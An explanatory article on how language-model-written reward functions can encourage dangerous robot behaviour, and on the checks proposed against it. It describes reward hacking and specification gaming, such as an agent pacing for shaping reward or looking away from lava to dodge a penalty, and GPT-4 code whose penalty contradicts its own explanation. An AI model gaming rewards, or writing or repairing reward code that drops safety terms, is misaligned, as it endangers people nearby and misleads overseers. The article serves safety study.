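# Safety checks on reward functions written by language models

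## How a language model writes a reward function

Reinforcement learning uses trial and error to train a program, called the agent, to act in an environment. A second program, the reward function, gives the agent a numerical score for each step or outcome, and training adjusts the agent to maximize its total score. Engineers have long written reward functions by hand. Since 2023, researchers have also had large language models write them from a description of the task in words, and on many simulated robots these generated rewards train the agent about as well as an expert's do. But a generated reward can omit a hazard or give it too little weight, and an agent trained on it may then score well while behaving dangerously. Researchers have proposed several checks against this, at different points between the task description and the finished robot.

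### The terms of reinforcement learning

Take an invented warehouse cart that has to bring a box to a loading bay. Two routes lead there: a short one of ten steps, through an aisle where people pick stock, and a long one of sixteen steps round the outside. The *state* is everything about the situation that matters for what happens next, here the positions of the cart, the box and the people. An *action* is a single move of the cart. The *policy* is the rule by which the cart chooses an action in each state, and it is the policy that training changes. An episode is one attempt at the delivery, from start to finish, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over the episode, with later rewards usually counting for less:

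G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained robot arms with values of 0.95 and 0.99. Suppose the cart's reward function gives 10 on arrival at the bay and nothing before. With γ at 0.95, the short route returns 10 × 0.95⁹, about 6.3, and the long route returns 10 × 0.95¹⁵, about 4.6. Training will favour the short route, although the reward function has no term for speed or people.

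A reward given only on arrival is hard to learn from. An untrained cart moves more or less at random, and every reward is zero until it happens to reach the bay, so training has no signal to learn from. Designers therefore add smaller rewards along the way, for instance for every metre nearer to the bay, which is called reward shaping. A reward function is *dense* if it gives a reward at nearly every step and *sparse* if it gives one only at the end. The extra rewards can change which behaviour gets the highest total reward. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this never happens if the bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any function that assigns a value to each state. Over an episode such bonuses cancel except at the start and the end, so the cart gains nothing by driving back and forth. Most shaping, whether done by hand or by machine, does not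 use this form.

Writing a reward function by hand is slow. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they design rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% said their rewards are sub-optimal.

### The Eureka loop

Eureka hands that trial and error to GPT-4. It keeps two measures apart. One is the task score F, which a person supplies and which measures how well a finished policy does the job. The other is the reward function R, which training actually uses. If A(R) is the policy that comes out of training on R, the aim is to find the code R for which F(A(R)) is highest. The search goes like this:

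1. A script extracts from the simulator's source code the part that defines what the agent observes. GPT-4 receives this with a short task description, such as "To make the humanoid run as fast as possible".
2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions, independently of one another. Each has to return the total reward and also the separate components behind it.
3. For every program that runs without error, the simulator trains a policy.
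4. The task score ranks the policies, and the reward behind the best one becomes the parent of the next round.
5. A script lists how each component and the task score moved during training. GPT-4 receives this list (the "reward reflection") along with the winning code, and writes 16 new versions.

Ma and colleagues ran five searches per environment, each with five rounds of 16 reward functions, which gave up to 400 reward functions for each task. One search took less than a day on a machine with eight GPUs. Generating 16 programs per round partly guards against crashes. If each program independently had a 50% chance of crashing, all 16 would crash about once in 65,000 rounds. In practice, at least one program ran in the first round of every environment.

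The prompt lets GPT-4 use only inputs that the environment code defines. This keeps the programs executable, but it also means the reward cannot account for a hazard that those inputs do not record, even indirectly, however carefully someone words the task.

In the reflection step, GPT-4 is instructed to rescale, rewrite or drop any reward component that hardly changes during training, and to bring any component that is much larger than the rest into range. In one round for the humanoid, the reward was the sum of two exponentials, one of forward speed and one of torso height. The speed term rose from about 1 to over 200, while the height term stayed near 3.3. GPT-4's next version damped both terms and added a penalty for energy use, and the task score rose from 3.79 to 4.37. When Ma and colleagues reduced the feedback to the task score alone, results on the nine tasks from IsaacGym, NVIDIA's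 robot simulator, fell by 28.6% on average.

### What the scores measured

The main results, now three years old, come from 29 simulated environments with ten kinds of robot. The paper reports that GPT-4's rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% appears to include ties, because the generated rewards matched or exceeded the expert ones on all nine IsaacGym tasks and 15 of 20 two-handed manipulation tasks, which is 24 of 29. The 52% is based on a scale where the expert's reward scores 1 and training directly on the task score gives 0. Each task's result is limited to the range from 0 to 3 before averaging, which keeps a few very large improvements from dominating the average but would also hide how far a failure fell below zero. The paper scores each training run by the best of its ten checkpoints, including runs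 with expert rewards. It uses the same task score to select the winning reward and to evaluate it.

The larger safety gap is that none of the 29 task scores measures contact force, damage or harm to anything nearby. The humanoid's score is its progress per step, and the cabinet task scores 1 if the drawer opens past the 0.39 mark and 0 otherwise. An arm that wrenches the drawer open therefore scores the same as one that eases it open, and nothing in the search favoured gentle rewards. For the cabinet, GPT-4 wrote one of the stronger rewards the search found, with a normalised score of 11.98. It adds exp(20 × opening) to two terms that can never exceed 1. At the 0.39 mark the exponential is worth about 2,400, so the other terms have little effect on the total, and no term limits how hard the arm pulls.

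A term meant to restrain behavior can also be faulty. On a task where a robot hand turns an object to a target orientation, GPT-4 wrote a penalty for large angular velocities. The code applies a penalty of exp(−10 × (ω − 5)) whenever the speed ω exceeds 5. The penalty is close to 1 just above the limit, but it falls to 0.007 at a speed of 5.5 and is almost zero at 6. A very fast spin is therefore penalized less than a slightly fast one, which is the opposite of what GPT-4's accompanying explanation described. The task score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43, and Ma and colleagues present the exchange as an example of reward reflection. A loop that uses only the task score cannot detect this kind of fault.

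Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a task score may not fully capture what people want. In a further experiment, they replaced the automatic summary with a person's written comments.

### Other designs, and the method in 2026

Text2Reward does not use a population of candidates. An expert outlines the environment as compact Python classes, and GPT-4 receives this outline with the goal, a list of useful functions and sometimes one solved example from a similar task. GPT-4 then writes a free-form program with whatever branches and geometry it needs, whereas the earlier Language to Rewards only let a model call and set ready-made terms. An interpreter runs the code and returns any error messages until the errors are gone, which cut the failure rate from 10% to nearly zero. For the goal of pushing a chair to a marked spot, the program subtracts the distance between gripper and chair, adds staged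 bonuses while the chair's tilt is under 36 degrees, and sets the stage reward to −5 beyond that. Someone who can read Python can see what the program rewards and penalizes, and most of the later checks depend on this.

Xie and colleagues found that the generated rewards were comparable to or better than expert ones on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks. They also used generated rewards to train six new movements, such as a back flip, with success rates of at least 94%, though they judged success themselves from videos. On one manipulation task, opening a door, the generated reward trained faster than the expert's, partly because it left out the last stage, steadying the door. A comparison of success rates makes leaving out this kind of precaution look like an improvement.

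Eureka still needs a person to write the task score. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, November 2025) presents LEARN-Opt, which removes that requirement. The user supplies only a description of the system and the objective. A language model uses these to draft its own measures of good performance and turn them into code. Three analysers produced this way each rank the trained policies, and a majority vote picks the winner. Cardenoso and Caarls ran LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times each on five simulated tasks, using the small model gpt-4.1-nano. The best LEARN-Opt run equalled or beat the best Eureka run on most tasks. For both systems, however, the average run fell short of the simulator's default reward on all five tasks when training started from fresh random seeds. On the four-legged robot task, policies trained with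 the default reward reached a mean speed of 7.04, compared with 8.07 for LEARN-Opt's best reward and 5.30 for its average one.

So finding a good generated reward means generating many and discarding most, and the measure used to choose among them matters a great deal. In LEARN-Opt, the same kind of model writes both the reward and the measure from the same description. If the description never mentions people in the aisle, both may leave them out. The experiments don't show how often this happens, because the outside metrics that Cardenoso and Caarls used for the final comparison again record only task success.

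Work from 2026 keeps Eureka's loop and mostly improves the search. *RF-Agent* organises the candidates in a tree, instead of always refining the best one from the latest batch, but still needs a full round of policy training for each new batch. *R²E* gives parallel copies of the model specialised roles. *Beyond Scripted Search* observes that Eureka and its successors all use a preset rule to choose which past candidates the model sees next, and tests an agentic search against them with limits of 72 or 128 reward functions. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* drops reinforcement learning and has the model revise its code after single trials, which needs less computation but reaches a somewhat lower peak performance.

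Other systems also rely less on human-written measures. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a system that searches for a racing agent's reward function without a task score. The Eureka-style baseline in *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) replaces Eureka's fixed rule with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, which compares the candidates and decides how to proceed. That baseline ran two rounds of two candidates, a much narrower search than Eureka's.

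### Where checks can enter the loop

Su, Sun and Yu (2026) welcome this development in *The End of Reward Engineering*, a position paper arguing that objectives in plain language will replace hand-made rewards in multi-agent systems. They briefly concede that a language model can write a reward that sounds right but is unsafe, and they list four remedies: reward critics, meaning a second language model or a formal verifier that inspects the code; safe templates that restrict what the model may write; extensive testing in simulation; and human approval of reward changes where safety is critical. They ran no experiments, and none of the five they propose would measure whether a critic, a template or a simulator catches unsafe rewards. The closest would test, with 60 participants, whether people predict and correct an agent's behaviour better from a description in words than from reward code.

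The passage does not assign the remedies to stages, but Eureka's steps make the places fairly clear.

| Defence | Point in the loop | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted template | While the model writes (step 2) | The form of the program |
| Review by a second model | After writing, before training (between steps 2 and 3) | The code and the task description |
| Formal verification | At the same point for the code; after step 3 for the policy | A precise specification, and whether the code or policy meets it |
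| Simulation testing | After training (step 4) | The behaviour of the trained policy |
| Human approval | Before a revised reward goes into training, or before the policy goes onto a machine | Code, test results or videos |

Each round's programs descend from the previous round's winner, so a fault in an early winner can persist to the end. A check before training can remove the faulty program before it becomes a parent. Testing in simulation comes later but adds comparatively little work, since the loop already trains and runs every policy in a simulator, though somebody has to write a second score that counts harm. Human approval of every program is impractical because nobody will read 400 reward functions for one task with much care. A reviewer could read the winner of each round, or only the final one, but a task score would already have selected those rewards.

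## How a generated reward comes to encourage dangerous behaviour

The dangerous generated rewards run without error and train a competent policy that scores well on its task, whereas a reward that crashes does little harm because the error stops the training run. Most of the faults that make a reward dangerous fit into two or three lines of code, and the invented warehouse cart example is enough to show them.

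The reward function gives the cart 10 for reaching the loading bay and subtracts 0.1 for every second on the way. The short route, through the aisle, takes 10 seconds and has a 5% chance of hitting someone. The long route takes 16 seconds and has no risk of a collision with a person. To keep the sums simple, rewards are not discounted, and a cart that hits someone still delivers its box.

### A hazard left out, or put in backwards

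Suppose the instruction is to deliver the box as fast as possible, and the language model writes this:

```python
reward = -0.1                  # every second
if at_bay:
    reward += 10
```

The short route returns 10 − 1 = 9 and the long one 10 − 1.6 = 8.4, so training favours the aisle. Hitting a person does not change the return. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) wrote in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that an objective which covers one aspect of a large environment may implicitly express indifference to the rest. In their example, a robot that has to carry a box across a room knocks over a vase in its path. Even a tiny advantage on the task can be enough to cause such damage, and the cart saves six seconds by taking the aisle. A penalty for breaking the vase protects only the vase, and it may not be feasible to list everything else the robot could damage.

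A program can also appear to cover a hazard and still miss it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Auto MC-Reward*, had GPT-4 write rewards for an agent in the video game Minecraft, where lava often kills agents that explore underground. They warn that the code may contain the wrong word for it:

```python
if "magma" in visible_blocks:  # the right name is "lava"
    reward -= 1
```

This runs, and someone skimming the code will see a lava penalty, but lava never triggers it.

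A reversed sign is worse than an omission.

```python
if contact:
    reward += 5                # should be -= 5
```

Each collision now earns as much reward as 50 seconds of driving, so training pushes the cart towards people. In *Language Models as Efficient Reward Function Searchers for Custom-Environment Multi-Objective Reinforcement*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o to write reward functions for a group of simulated data-collecting vehicles. The first drafts could contain miscalculated distances to the boundary and what the researchers call symbolic errors, which probably means wrong signs. The researchers also reversed the sign of the collision term themselves to test a reward critic.

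A positive reward for a collision can be deliberate, though. *Quantitative Representation of Scenario Difficulty for Autonomous Driving* (2024) trains the surrounding traffic to create difficult situations for a self-driving car under test, and its hand-written reward function gives 200 for a crash. A reviewer could not tell whether that value was a mistake without knowing the program's purpose, so reviewers need the task description along with the code.

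### A penalty too small for its probability

Now let the model name the right event and get the sign right:

```python
if contact:
    reward -= 5
```

The contact penalty of 5 is half the value of a delivery, but the cart incurs it on only one short trip in twenty. It therefore averages 0.25 per trip, less than the 0.6 the aisle saves in time. The short route is worth 8.75, compared with 8.4 for the other route. With a contact penalty of c, the short route is worth 9 − 0.05c, so the dangerous route earns more reward whenever c is below 12.

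The threshold is the saving divided by the probability of the accident, 0.6 / 0.05 = 12. If the cart hit someone on 1% of short trips, the penalty would have to exceed 60, and at one trip in ten thousand it would have to exceed 6,000. The penalty for a rare accident therefore has to be so large that it looks unreasonable next to the other terms. A language model or a person who picks a round number similar in size to those terms will usually set the penalty too low. The accident probability also depends on how the finished policy drives, which nobody knows when the model writes the code.

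Settings outside the reward function also change the threshold. If a collision halfway along ends the episode, the cart also loses its delivery, so a penalty above 2.5 is enough. With a discount factor of 0.95 per second, one of the values in Text2Reward, the threshold for a halfway collision rises to about 49, because discounting reduces the value of arriving later by the long route. A reader therefore can't tell from the reward code alone whether a penalty of 20 is enough.

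### Reading off the risk that a reward accepts

The same calculation works in the other direction: given the penalty, it yields the accident rate that the reward accepts. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, turned this into a general test. It needs three outcomes. B is a safe one that the agent can have for certain, often by doing nothing. C is a gamble that comes off, and A is the same gamble gone wrong. If G is the return of each, the test solves for the probability p at which

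G(B) = p · G(C) + (1 − p) · G(A)

At that p, the gamble and the safe choice have the same expected reward, so the reward favours the gamble whenever the accident rate is below 1 − p. For the cart with a penalty of 5, the long route (B) scores 8.4, a short trip without a collision (C) scores 9, and a short trip with a collision (A) scores 4, which gives p = 0.88. The cart therefore gets a higher average reward by taking the short route, which saves six seconds per trip, as long as it hits a person on fewer than 12% of trips. Hardly anyone would write a safety rule that allows this accident rate, but a penalty of 5 has the same effect.

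Knox and colleagues applied the method to reward functions for self-driving cars, all published before language models wrote such code. They surveyed 19 papers and studied ten closely, and could do the calculation for nine of those ten. They first made a simpler comparison, between a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and a car that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the car that crashed the higher return.

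Knox and colleagues then converted each reward's accepted risk into kilometres per collision. Even the strictest of the nine would allow a policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver. The teenager's crash rate is a rough estimate, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game, which they say nobody should judge by real-road standards. They also left out discounting, which nearly all the papers use in training and which can shift such a threshold considerably, as the cart shows. But these corrections would have to be very large to close a 2,000-fold gap.

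Raising the collision penalty can teach an agent to stand still. An untrained agent crashes constantly, so if the penalty is large enough, not moving is the best policy it can find. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen and suggest either starting from a reasonably good policy or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves. With the second approach, the finished policy is still trained with the full penalty.

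### A reward collected without doing the task

Suppose the cart also gets a shaping reward for moving nearer to the bay:

```python
if distance < previous_distance:
    reward += 0.5              # no charge for moving away
```

Suppose the cart covers a metre per second and the short route is ten metres long. A delivery now earns 14. But the cart can also roll one metre forward and one metre back, which gains 0.5 and loses 0.2 every two seconds. After about 93 seconds, it has collected as much reward as a delivery earns. If an episode lasts two minutes, the highest-scoring policy is to shuttle back and forth, possibly in the aisle, where the cart would spend far longer near people than it would during any delivery. The form of shaping that Ng, Harada and Russell described would subtract the bonus when the cart rolled back.

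In *Auto MC-Reward*, a generated reward encouraged an agent searching for diamond ore underground to keep moving, and the agent learned to pace back and forth. Li and colleagues had fixed the size of the rewards at 0.1 for an intermediate signal and 1 for the final goal, so GPT-4 chose only the signs. With their discount factor of 0.99, an agent that collected 0.1 at every step forever would receive a discounted total of 10, ten times the reward for finding the diamond. Li and colleagues used a separate call to GPT-4 to analyse the records of failed runs, which identified the pacing, and the next version of the reward encouraged the agent to go where it had not yet been.

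Hand-written rewards have the same weakness. In a well-known case from 2016, a boat in a racing game circled to pick up bonus items instead of finishing the course. Knox and colleagues propose checking for a suspected loophole by editing the odd behaviour out of a recorded run, with as few changes as possible, and comparing the returns of the two versions. If the original scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole.

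### A penalty evaded by not looking

The first version of the Minecraft agent's reward penalised loss of health but had no term for lava, and the agent kept dying in it. GPT-4 then added a penalty for lava that stayed in view. The agent learned to look up or down so that no lava was visible, which kept it from exploring properly. After a third revision restricted how far it could tilt its view, the agent turned left or right, away from the lava, and went on searching.

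For the cart, the corresponding line would be:

```python
if person_in_camera_view:
    reward -= 1
```

Turning the camera towards the shelves avoids the penalty even though the person is still in the aisle. Amodei and colleagues imagined the same problem in 2016, with a cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess and so disables its own vision. The penalty is faulty because it depends on what the camera shows rather than on where people are. In a simulator, the penalty could use people's true positions. GPT-4 had no such option for lava in *Auto MC-Reward*, because the reward function received the distance to the nearest block of each type only within the visible range.

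The fix for lava created the looking-away problem, so each new reward term needs its own check. With the final reward, the agent escaped lava in 70% of cases, up from 46.8% for the imitation-trained agent that Li and colleagues started from. It still died in 45.2% of runs, which is tolerable in a game.

### Faults in the instruction

Sometimes the code is a fair rendering of the instruction and the trouble starts earlier. "Deliver quickly and keep clear of people" could become either of these:

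```python
# Reading A: do not pass too close
if nearest_person < 0.3:       # metres, charged once per trip
    reward -= 5

# Reading B: do not enter an occupied aisle
if entering_aisle and people_in_aisle:
    reward -= 5
```

Suppose the aisle is always occupied and the cart passes within 30 centimetres of someone on one short trip in ten. Under reading A, the cart loses an average of 0.5 per short trip, so the short route is worth 9 − 0.5 = 8.5 and the cart still drives through the aisle. Under reading B, it loses 5 on every short trip, so the short route is worth 9 − 5 = 4 and the cart takes the long way round. The penalty is 5 under both readings, but it keeps the cart out of the aisle only under B, because there it applies on every trip through the aisle.

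Su and colleagues illustrate the general problem with the instruction "agents should cooperate", which might mean sharing resources, keeping out of one another's way or actively helping. They note that different models, or one model with different prompts, may write substantially different rewards from the same sentence. Xie, Xu and colleagues try to resolve such ambiguities before any code is written. They restate each requirement as a number, such as zero collisions, and have a language model look for unclear passages in the task description. These steps would force a choice between A and B only if someone noticed that there was one to make.

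An instruction can also be clear and harmful. A manager who is tired of delays asks for a cart that never slows down for anyone in the aisle, and the model obliges:

```python
if in_aisle and speed < 1.0:
    reward -= 2
```

When the request itself has a harmful aim, a reviewer who compares the code with it will find no bug, because the code does what was requested. Refusing all such requests would block some useful ones. *AED* (2025), for example, uses model-written rewards to find a driving policy's weaknesses before the policy is used in real traffic. Someone therefore has to judge the purpose of the reward, which the prompt may not state.

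### How the search loop selects against safety terms

The faults described so far can occur in a single reward function. A search such as Eureka's adds another risk, because it keeps whichever candidate has the best task score. Suppose two candidates for the cart are identical except that one penalises contact by 5 and the other by 20. The first trains a cart that uses the aisle, and the second trains one that goes round. If the task score is deliveries per hour and the return trip takes no time, the first cart scores 360 and the second 225. The search keeps the candidate with the weaker penalty and bases the next round on it. The fault at this step is in the selection, since the language model did propose the safer version.

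*DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024), a successor to Eureka for real robots, describes this effect in its own method. A policy can often score higher in simulation by overexerting the motors or moving unnaturally, so the search favours rewards without safety terms, such as a penalty on motor torque. Adding these terms to the winning reward afterwards is awkward because a person has to define them and they interact with terms that the search tuned without them. A safety term that outweighs the rest can make the robot too cautious to do its job.

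DrEureka therefore asks for safety terms in the prompt, so that the language model can balance them with the task terms from the start. But it still keeps the candidate with the highest task score, so a program that neglects the safety instruction can be chosen over one that follows it.

Eureka's reflection step may also make dangerous behaviour more likely, since its prompt lets GPT-4 drop any reward component that hardly changes during training. If a contact penalty works perfectly, the cart never hits anyone and the penalty stays at zero throughout training. A penalty on an accident too rare to occur in training also stays at zero. In either case, GPT-4 could follow the prompt's advice and delete the term that was keeping people safe.

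### Hackable rewards

Could some reward be good enough that maximising it never does damage? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the question a precise form. They compare a proxy, the reward that training uses, with a true reward that captures everything the designer cares about. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the true reward and J₂(π) its expected return under the proxy. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ for which

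J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward and a true reward form a hackable pair if some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. Suppose a short route earns 9 before penalties but has a 5% chance of hitting a person, while a long route earns 8.4 with no such risk. The true penalty for hitting a person is 1,000, but the generated reward, which serves as the proxy, subtracts only 5. The proxy returns are then 8.75 for the short route and 8.4 for the long one, while the true returns are 9 − 50 = −41 and 8.4. The short route has the higher proxy return and the lower true return, so the pair is hackable.

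An incomplete reward can sometimes pass this test. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom never ranks a less valuable set of rooms above a more valuable one, although it may rank two sets equally when their values differ. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic does get the order wrong, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms.

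The robot either cleans a room or does not. Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies can instead choose their actions with any probabilities, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same value or the two rank all policies identically. This remains true even if we consider only policies that are close to the best, or only those that are almost deterministic.

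The cart shows why. Keep the true cost at 1,000, let the generated reward charge 200, and let the cart refuse a job, which is worth 0. Both rewards put the three choices in the same order:

| Choice | Generated reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Long route | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Refuse the job | 0 | 0 |
| Short route | −1 | −41 |
| Toss a coin between the two routes | 3.7 | −16.3 |

The generated reward scores the coin toss higher than refusing, while the true reward scores it much lower. A reviewer who compared only the first three rows would find nothing wrong. To rule out every reversal of this kind, a generated reward has to get the relative sizes of all the gaps between outcomes right, which makes it in effect the true reward on another scale.

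For a finite list of policies, Skalse and colleagues show that harmless proxies do exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that their proof needs, which excludes only degenerate cases, and extends the idea to simulators, which may be wrong even when the reward is right. For example, the cart might have a contact penalty of 20, above the threshold of 12, but be trained in a simulator where it hits someone on only 1% of short trips. The short route is then worth 8.8 in the simulator, more than the long route's 8.4, but only 8.0 in the real warehouse. The paper proves that such reversals are essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large, and that even a short list of policies does not guarantee that they can be avoided.

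These theorems show that bad changes of policy exist, but training may not find them. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. The definition also counts cases that hardly matter, such as a policy with a low proxy return and a very high true return, which training would be unlikely to reach.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less strict definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. The definition covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. The cart's generated reward is hackable by this definition too. If the reference policy always takes the long route, it never hits anyone, so the generated and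 true rewards agree at every step and correlate perfectly. Records of that policy would therefore show no fault in the generated reward, but training on it, with its penalty of 5, sends the cart into the aisle.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking means limiting the possible policies or how hard training optimises, unless designers give up reward maximisation. They also recommend validating a learned policy before deployment. It follows that, without the true reward, no check can certify that generated reward code is safe to maximise over all policies, and designers who could write down the true reward would not need a proxy. A check can still rule out particular faults or examine the learned policy.

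### What is peculiar to generated rewards

Most of these faults are older than language models. Knox and colleagues tested nine driving rewards written by people, and all nine accepted too much risk. Tuning a reward until the results look good is also an old practice. Researchers behind eight of the papers they studied described how they designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the published driving rewards, and they suspect this is because the designers would have noticed and fixed them. An automated loop does the same tuning without a person watching, unless someone adds that step.

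Language models often include the obvious hazards when they write rewards for a familiar setting. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) sorted the components of 200 generated rewards for a racing game, and the ten most common kinds included collision avoidance and penalties for leaving the track and for jerky driving. However, the models may still give such hazards too little weight. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) tested two driving rewards written by language models. Agents trained on them had collision rates of 0.767 and 0.930, which stayed high throughout training, although the collisions happened at only about half a kilometre per hour. The paper concludes that generated reward code cannot reliably encode safe driving in mixed traffic. Two baselines are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion, especially in a paper that promotes a rival method, in which a vision-language model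 judges the danger from camera images.

Other faults come from the way language models write code. The magma example is one, since a model can easily use a word that is right in ordinary English but wrong in the program. *LARG, Language-based Automatic Reward and Goal Generation* (2023) attributes errors in its generated code mainly to gaps in the prompt and to hallucination, where the model makes things up.

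Automatic crash repair, which Text2Reward and several other systems use, is a less obvious source of dangerous rewards. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024) warns that the model may change the original logic to get rid of the error. If the contact penalty refers to a sensor that the simulator does not have, the quickest repair is to delete the penalty, and the program then runs without errors. The system in that paper instead discards a program that fails its test and has the model write a new one.

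## Limiting what the model may write: templates, automata and separate safety costs

Automatic crash repair can delete a contact penalty because the language model can rewrite the code that contains it. Designers can prevent this with a reward template, a fixed form in which they write the penalty themselves and the model fills in only the gaps. The gaps hold whole functions in the loosest templates and only numbers in the tightest. Another kind of restriction removes the hazard from the reward and limits it separately.

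### A fixed payment for finishing

The loosest template fixes only the last lines of the program. Turcato, Iovino and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Towards Autonomous Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Robotic Manipulation with Large Language Models*. It is part of ARCHIE, their system for training a two-armed robot in simulation. A user describes the task in words and says what counts as success and as failure. GPT-4 then writes shaping terms of any form, a test for success and, where the task needs one, a test for failure, which ends the episode. The prompt dictates how the program combines these pieces. Every step pays the sum of the shaping terms, and a successful step also pays

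10 × T × max(B, 1)

where T is the greatest number of steps in an episode and B is the sum of the positive shaping terms at that step.

The completion reward keeps the shaping terms from outweighing the reward for finishing the task. Suppose a reward for pushing a block subtracts the distance to the target and adds a bonus for touching the block. If the bonus is large, a robot can collect most of the available reward just by holding on to the block. Under the template, the completion reward is at least ten times the most the robot can have collected before finishing, provided that each bonus is highest when the robot succeeds. The cart that rolled back and forth for its shaping reward would therefore earn far more by delivering the box.

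Turcato and colleagues tested the template on three simple tasks in a two-dimensional simulator. For each task, GPT-4 wrote ten rewards with the template and ten without it, and each reward was used to train ten agents. Agents trained on the template rewards solved all three tasks consistently, while the others were much less consistent. The free-form rewards were first attempts, without the later rounds Eureka would have given them, so the result applies only to systems that write a reward once. ARCHIE's rewards reached high success rates on most of ten tasks with the simulated two-armed robot. In the printed code for one of these tasks, stacking two cubes, two weights have the comment "manual", which suggests that someone adjusted them by hand.

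All of these figures count successes. The prompt gives poor advice on hazards. It tells GPT-4 that penalties for unwanted actions should be "very small in absolute value" compared with positive rewards, but a penalty for a rare accident has to be large, as the cart showed. The consequences are visible in the printed program for a task in which the robot lifts a vial out of its rack. The instruction includes the words "avoid to touch the vial carrier itself", but the program looks up the carrier's position and never uses it. No term penalises touching the carrier, and the failure test doesn't check for it.

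The reward guards against a hazard better if the user lists it as a failure. In another task, the robot lifts a blue cube that stands near a red one, and moving the red cube by 5 millimetres counts as failure. GPT-4 set the penalty to the distance moved in metres, about 0.005, while each finger on the blue cube earns a bonus of 3. The penalty alone would be too small to have any effect, but the failure test ends the episode, so the robot loses the reward for finishing.

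The same rule would help the cart, up to a point. Suppose an episode lasts 120 one-second steps, so that the reward for delivery is at least 1,200, and contact with a person ends the trip. A 5% chance of losing 1,200 lowers the expected reward by 60, a hundred times the 0.6 gained by taking the faster aisle. Discounting can undo this. ARCHIE trains with a discount factor of 0.99, so delivering six steps later by the long route shrinks the delivery reward by 5.9%, while the risk of a collision in the aisle shrinks it by only 5%. Training would therefore favour the aisle again, and a larger delivery reward would not help, because it scales both losses equally.

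### Fixed sizes, free signs

*Auto MC-Reward*, the Minecraft system, goes a step further and takes the size of the reward away from the model. GPT-4 writes one function for final outcomes, such as finding the diamond or dying, and another for signals along the way. The program keeps only the sign of each:

R = sgn(sparse) + 0.1 × sgn(dense)

Here sgn is 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. Li and colleagues chose this format so that GPT-4 could focus on the situations that matter instead of tuning numbers. The reward at each step is between −1.1 and 1.1, so no term can dominate the others as the exponential did in Eureka's drawer reward. The model still writes the conditions, so it can still misspell names or reverse signs.

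Bounding the reward at each step does not bound the return. As the pacing Minecraft agent showed, dense reward collected forever adds up to 10 at a discount factor of 0.99, while the penalty for death is only 1. Eleven steps of dense reward are enough to outweigh that penalty. Dying also ends the dense reward, which gives an agent that is earning it a reason to stay alive. The problem is worse when the dense reward is negative. An agent that receives −0.1 at every step gets a total of −10 if it lives on and −1 if it walks into the lava, so walking into the lava gives the higher return.

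The format also rules out a large enough collision penalty. Suppose the cart's reward used this format, with 1 for a delivery, −0.1 for every second and −1 for a collision. The aisle still saves 0.6 and still carries a 5% risk of collision, so the penalty would have to exceed 12 to outweigh the saving, but the format allows at most 1. A designer who fixes the sizes has to get them right for every task that will use the template.

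### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

Ng, Harada and Russell's form of shaping lets the model write a function of any size without changing which policy is best. The designers supply a base reward, the model writes only the potential Φ, and the program uses Φ to compute the bonus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for each move.

Take an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. With discounting, its bonuses add up to

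(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Φ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, as does Φ(s₂). If Φ is zero wherever an episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) is left. A policy does not influence its starting state, so the shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and preserves their ranking.

Suppose Φ is −0.5 times the cart's distance to the bay, which is ten metres at the start, and there is no discounting. Each metre closer to the bay adds 0.5 to the reward, and each metre further away subtracts 0.5. The total added is 5 on both routes, so the short one returns 14 and the long one 13.4. The difference is still 0.6.

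Even if the model uses the wrong word inside Φ, reverses its sign or multiplies it by a million, the policy with the highest return is still the one that the base reward favours, though training may slow down or get stuck. The guarantee fails if the program doesn't set Φ to the required value when an episode ends, because the shaping terms can then add up to different totals for a crash and a delivery. It also fails if the program uses a different γ from the one in training, because the terms no longer cancel.

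The guarantee applies equally to a bad base reward. Under the cart's base reward, which has no term for people, the aisle is the best route, and no potential can change that. Someone still has to write a base reward that accounts for the hazard and gives it enough weight, which was already the hard part.

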